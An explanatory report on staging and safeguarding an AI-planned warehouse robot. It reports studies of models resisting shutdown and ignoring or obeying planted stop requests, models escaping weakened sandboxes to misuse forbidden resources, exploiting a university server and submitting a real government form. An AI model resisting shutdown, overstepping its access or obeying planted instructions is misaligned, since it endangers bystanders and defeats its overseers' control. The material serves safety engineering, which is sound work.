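Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the models were confused about priorities, because they had been told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown but not which came first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, even when they said that a more capable system would replace the model. A participant in a project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with wording modelled on DeepMind's. By the 3/n rule, the second result is still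 consistent with a true resistance rate of up to 3%.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Schlatter and colleagues also connect the resistance to unfinished tasks, as their paper's title indicates, and DeepMind argued mainly against the idea that models want to survive. The motive makes little difference to someone pressing a stop button. Warehouse instructions often conflict, for example when the planner has to clear every order by six o'clock and also stop on request. DeepMind's finding does suggest a simple precaution, which is to tell the model that stopping takes priority over everything else and explain how to comply.

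Thorstad argues that the evidence gives little support to claims that AI systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- the task involved no significant harm;
- it was one study of one task;
- most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, xAI's Grok 4;
- clearer instructions weakened the effect.

On the third point, he reports that the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5 resisted in 0% of trials and its o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown overrode any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

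These are good objections to a forecast of catastrophe, but they are weaker for a robot, because a single ignored stop can injure someone and 2% is one request in 50. The comparison also uses instructions in the user's message, whereas a company would normally put a standing rule in the system prompt, where such instructions worked less well.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent that expects better results from staying on will prevent a shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes what a sensible agent expects, because people usually have a reason for making it. He acknowledges that this reasoning, which is also the logic of the off-switch game, depends on agents that care what people want.

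He also warns of a "safety tax", the performance a system loses when training makes it easier to stop. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In his example, such an agent picks at random between a short run and a longer one in which it could collect more. A robot trained that way might have no reason to recharge its battery. Another advantage of a hardware stop is that it leaves the planner's abilities unchanged.

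### Stop requests that a model can check

Thorstad's objection about a single task has carried less weight since October 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then asked seven recent models to respond. In the main experiment, they ran 63,000 tests and gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried the operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. These rates are far lower than those in Schlatter and colleagues' study, but the models had no shutdown mechanism to sabotage, and failing to comply usually meant carrying on with the work.

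They also ran tests without the signature check, in which the models had to guess whether a request was genuine. In some of these, the request was planted in a file the model read during its task, so the correct response was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without check | Obeyed a planted request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
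| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

The results, all from one set of tasks, resemble the problem with the radio link. Gemini rarely ignored its operator but also stopped for almost anyone, while Qwen never obeyed a planted request but ignored nearly half of the real ones. The tests may somewhat exaggerate this contrast, because every planted request used the wording that models obeyed most readily in real requests. A warehouse planner that reads camera images could pick up a planted request from a sheet of paper taped to a shelf.

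Signatures greatly improved most models' compliance, but did not make it complete. In the recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had verified the signature. Some models put submitting finished work ahead of stopping. Others received an order to stop along with a warning that their budget was nearly used up, and treated the warning as a reason to hurry. A robot's planner might treat a low-battery warning the same way.

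Even on the easiest tasks, the average failure rate is 0.8%, or about one request in 125. A day of automated presses could show that the stop circuit in the previous section fails less than 0.1% of the time. The company can reasonably send the planner a stop request so that it can finish tidily, as long as a separate device stops the robot if the planner doesn't.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure", and that the system come to a halt in a safe state. Like Article 15, Article 14 no longer applies directly to the warehouse robot.

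The reference to a safe state suits a humanoid well, because it rules out a button that makes the robot fall on someone. But the wording does not require the stop to be independent of the AI system or to work when the network is down. Palisade's robot dog had a large, clearly marked stop button, and an inspector who pressed it once would probably have seen the robot shut down.

Article 14 also requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. In the off-switch game, a person who approves every proposal approves all the bad actions too, so the value of asking falls from 6 to 2, the same as if the robot had never asked. A remote operator who handles hundreds of plans a night could easily start approving everything. The company can check for this by occasionally inserting plainly wrong plans, with the robot held still, and counting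 how many the operator approves.

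## Connecting a robot in stages

In staged connection, a company gives a robot network access in steps, each with conditions for moving to the next. This is the main alternative to a single isolated test followed by full release. A stop button or kill switch protects people better when one robot is moving behind a fence than when 40 are moving among staff, and staged connection lets the company keep the robot in the first situation for longer.

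Each step should change as little as possible. The warehouse robot first goes online in the test hall, and it starts work among people only after it has worked online there. If the company made both changes on the same day and the robot then walked into a shelf, nobody could tell whether the real planner or the real warehouse had caused the collision.

### Six stages for the warehouse robot

| Stage | Entry condition | Faults it can newly reveal | Who bears the risk | What sends the robot back |
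|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The simulated robot matches a few measured runs of the real one | Falls, drops and collisions across thousands of combinations of load and floor | Nobody | Missing a pass mark that the company set beforehand |
| Isolated test network | A pass in simulation; checked isolation; a tested emergency stop | Effects of real floors, sensor noise and worn joints | Testers in the hall | Any fall, or any traffic nobody can explain |
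| Simulated internet | 300 clean trials in the hall | Bad responses to delays, lost links and people who mislead the robot | Testers in the hall | An unsafe halt when the link drops, or obedience to a hostile instruction |
| Filtered live connection, with a person approving each plan | 60 clean trials with bad links and hostile testers; a short list of permitted services | Differences between the real planner and its copy | Testers, and outsiders whom the robot could reach through a permitted service | An attempt to reach anything off the list, a dangerous plan, or clearly worse results than in the hall |
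| Small supervised deployment: one robot, first in a fenced aisle, then near staff | Results online close to those in the hall, including a period without approvals | Trouble with real orders, radio interference and people who are busy with something else | Warehouse staff | Contact with a person, a fall, a failed stop, or too many near misses |
| Wider release: 4 robots, then 40 | 60 working days without a dangerous failure | Rare failures, blocked aisles and an overloaded planner | Staff, visitors and anyone else whose robots get the same updates | The same fault in two robots, or any injury |

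The 300 and 60 trials come from the earlier calculation, where they limited the overall failure rate to about 1.2%. That rate is good enough for a robot behind a fence but not for one among people, so the fence has to stay until the robot has a longer record.

A robot that fails should go back to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If it slips on dust in the warehouse, the company should add a trial on a dusty floor to the test in the hall, then repeat the stages that follow. If the robot went back only one stage, the earlier test would still miss the same fault in the next version.

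The company should set these conditions before a stage begins, because people under pressure tend to explain alarms away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from training its language models. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems and readmitted those only after repairing them. Even so, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

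### Approving plans by hand

Having a person approve every plan is practical for one robot. If the robot needs 100 plans approved a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, the work takes about 33 minutes a day. For 40 robots it would take more than 22 hours a day, so this safeguard has to end before wider release.

Waiting for approval also changes what the company is testing. A robot that waits 20 seconds for approval has to stand still, because if it kept walking, its camera image would be out of date by the time the approval came. So this stage doesn't test how the robot handles a new plan while walking. Before the robot leaves the hall, the company should let it act without approval for a while, still behind a fence, and have someone mark afterwards which plans they would have refused.

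Someone who approves plans all day may stop reading them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that, to reduce approval requests, Anthropic prefers to set a boundary in advance and let the model work freely inside it.

The same article describes Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026. Researchers gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened isolation, where they could reach useful but forbidden resources. Claude Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. These are not rates for everyday use, but the difference between models is a reason to put the boundary in the network equipment, where it should hold even if a planner's supplier replaces one model with another.

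### Offline, live or by stages

Not everyone who tests AI systems accepts that a live stage belongs in a test at all. Since its 2026 incidents, Anthropic has come closest to keeping evaluations offline. Its rules of 31 August apply to cybersecurity evaluations, both its own and those of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic asks testers to:

- run each evaluation in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default, where the only outside connection goes to the model itself;
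- verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment;
- confirm that every task can be solved;
- phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the network;
- monitor each run as it happens and end any that leaves its permitted scope.

Anthropic's own monitor blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company allows internet access case by case, after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits. It says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

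Most of these rules would suit the warehouse hall. The rule that tasks must be solvable is easy to overlook, but an order for an item the hall doesn't stock could lead the planner to look elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is the original source for reports that the company had cut its evaluations off from the internet. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also reports that the company dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says the restriction covers all internal evaluations.

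The behaviour behind this decision did less harm than the earlier hacking, but it is more relevant to a warehouse planner because some of it arose in ordinary work. According to ITmedia, a model running a scientific analysis got an error from a university's online tool, found a flaw in a script on the site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. In another case, an imitation government form would not open, so the model used its live access to submit the form on the real site. The warehouse company should therefore remove its copied services from the hall before it opens the live connection.

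OpenAI has also disabled live internet access during training. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes an earlier incident in which agents that could not open each other's local files uploaded a spreadsheet to a public service. OpenAI blamed a faulty file configuration and repaired it before disabling internet access.

The best reason for keeping a robot offline is that a leak harms people who never agreed to take part. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such a leak to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

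Deciding when to reconnect is difficult. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools blocked all the cases it had found. This shows that the tools catch known failures, but it is weaker evidence that they will catch new ones. More offline tests can help, but a system meant to work online must eventually connect to the real network. If Anthropic lifts its restriction once the safeguards are reliable, it will in practice be following a staged approach with a strict condition for going online.

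People who favour supervised testing on the live internet argue that tests on copies of it mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* partly supports them. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated the problem for those models. OpenAI could only have learned this by observing real use. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

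This evidence comes from models in ordinary use, not from models with reduced safeguards and access to the whole internet. Supervision is weak protection for such models, as the UK institute found when its agents acted against strangers for three days before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's offline default seems right for a system with hacking skills, disabled safeguards and a task that rewards breaking in. The warehouse robot is a better candidate for connecting in stages, because its planner needs only a few services and a fence can protect the people the robot is most likely to hurt. If the company replaced that planner with a general model that could run code, the filtered stage would become much riskier and should wait for the kind of monitoring that Anthropic now requires.

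### A pass mark for robots

Staged connection needs pass marks, and robotics has few. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, notes that software companies routinely use a hard pass/fail check before release, but that this has "no established equivalent in robotics". Kim works for the company behind ROBOGATE, a simulated test meant to supply one for robot arms. A policy passes only if it meets all five conditions:

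| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Average time per task | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline |

The collision rule is less strict than it sounds, because the suite has only 68 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent trials, a policy with a 4% chance of colliding in each one would finish the suite without a collision about one time in 16.

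Seven learned models failed every scenario, while a hand-written controller passed them all. One of the seven was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which Kim had trained further on data from LIBERO, an academic benchmark. It succeeded in 97.65% of tasks on LIBERO but in none of the 68 in ROBOGATE, which uses a different simulator. Kim concludes that academic scores do not predict readiness for industry. The result does show that a high score in one simulator may not carry over to another. But the gap probably reflects more than the change of simulator, because the model was trained on LIBERO's data and not on ROBOGATE's industrial scenarios. Without trials on a real arm, nobody knows which score is closer to the model's real-world performance.

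ROBOGATE is more useful for finding limits. It first spreads 20,000 simulated trials over a wide range of conditions, then runs 10,000 more where the robot succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time. All this takes less than 14 hours on one graphics card. One product is an equation for the friction μ* at which an attempt with an object of mass m (in kilograms) is as likely to fail as to succeed:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

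For a 0.5 kg object, μ* is about 0.56, and for a 1 kg object it is about 0.82. Above roughly 1.4 kg, it exceeds 1.2, the highest friction that Kim simulated. The equation applies to the simulated arm, not a humanoid, but the warehouse company could derive a similar limit for its own robot and check it in the hall with a few dozen boxes.

### Isolating one robot in a working fleet

In the later stages, the company needs a way to take one robot off the network without stopping the others. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small robots and a commercial firewall tool. Each robot had a tag that marked it as infected or not. When the tag changed to infected, a script moved the robot into a segment that blocked all its traffic. The controller then sent 17 test messages to an infected robot and got no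 reply. Clearing the tag restored the connection without a restart.

The experiment shows that the switching works, but little more. The researchers set the tags themselves, so they did not test whether anything would detect a compromised robot. They also flagged all three robots, so the experiment could not show whether the rest of a fleet would keep working. One of the researchers works for the tool's maker.

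The script checked the tags every five minutes, and a robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers 450 m in that time. An operator can shorten the interval, but cutting the network does not stop the motors, and it blocks the remote kill switch, which uses the same network. The company should therefore stop the robot before isolating it, or use robots that halt when they lose their permission signal. A firewall rule would also leave Bluetooth working, so someone still has to walk over and deal with the robot.

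### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a supervised stage in which developers can test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale. They must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, though in many cases silence for 30 days counts as approval. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and the developer must report serious incidents and then fix the problem or suspend the test.

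The article covers the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, which would not normally include a warehouse robot. Its conditions are still a good checklist for the small supervised deployment. Consent is particularly important because a company could easily assume that it has the consent of staff who have little choice about where they work.

The condition that the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions is one that does not transfer well to robots. A manager can withdraw a bad recommendation about a job applicant, but once a robot has fallen onto someone's foot, it is too late to reverse anything. For a robot, the protection has to come beforehand, from fences and speed limits.

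### Rare failures and faults of scale

Critics of staged release object that a small deployment misses rare failures. Suppose one robot does 100 tasks a day for 60 days without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05%, per task. A fleet of 40 would do 4,000 tasks a day, so at that rate it could still have two dangerous failures a day. To show that the fleet would have fewer than one a year, the company would need to run all 40 robots for about three years without a dangerous failure.

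Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used that rate to calculate in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Their calculation uses the same 3/n rule, with miles in place of trials.

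California allowed self-driving cars onto its roads in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, held all three permits in October 2023, when one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In a later recall, the company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a trial of one million miles would have had at most about a 10% chance of including such a crash.

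The state suspended Cruise's two driverless permits but left its permit for testing with a safety driver, in effect sending the cars back to an earlier stage. No outside authority can do the same with the warehouse robot unless the company gives someone independent the power to send it back.

Waymo's record is more encouraging. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is good evidence about injuries, which are fairly common, but 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance in the RAND calculation for deaths.

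Stages also limit how much harm a fault does before someone fixes it, although the objection is correct about what a small deployment can prove. Suppose the robot falls once in 10,000 tasks. One robot has a 45% chance of revealing the fault in 60 days, and four robots have a 91% chance. If the company then needs two weeks to find the cause and keeps the robots working, four robots would fall about 0.6 more times on average, and forty would fall about 5.6 more times.

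Near misses can reveal some faults sooner. If the robot stumbles 20 times for every fall, one robot would stumble about 12 times in those 60 days, enough for someone to notice. This works for faults that build up gradually, but probably not for a fault like Cruise's, which needed an unusual accident to set it off.

Faults that depend on the number of robots are harder to find, because they never appear when a single robot is tested, however long it runs. Waymo had one in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

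The warehouse company can look for such faults before it relies on 40 robots. It can send the planner recorded requests from 40 robots while only four are working. It can also run the whole fleet on a Sunday, when the building is empty, and then cut the network to all the robots at once. It should give each update to a few robots first, because an update that reaches all 40 at once can make them all fail at once. The Sunday test doesn't show how the robots work with staff in their way, so the company should still increase the number working on ordinary days in steps, and keep a smaller fleet through at least one busy season before it adds the rest.
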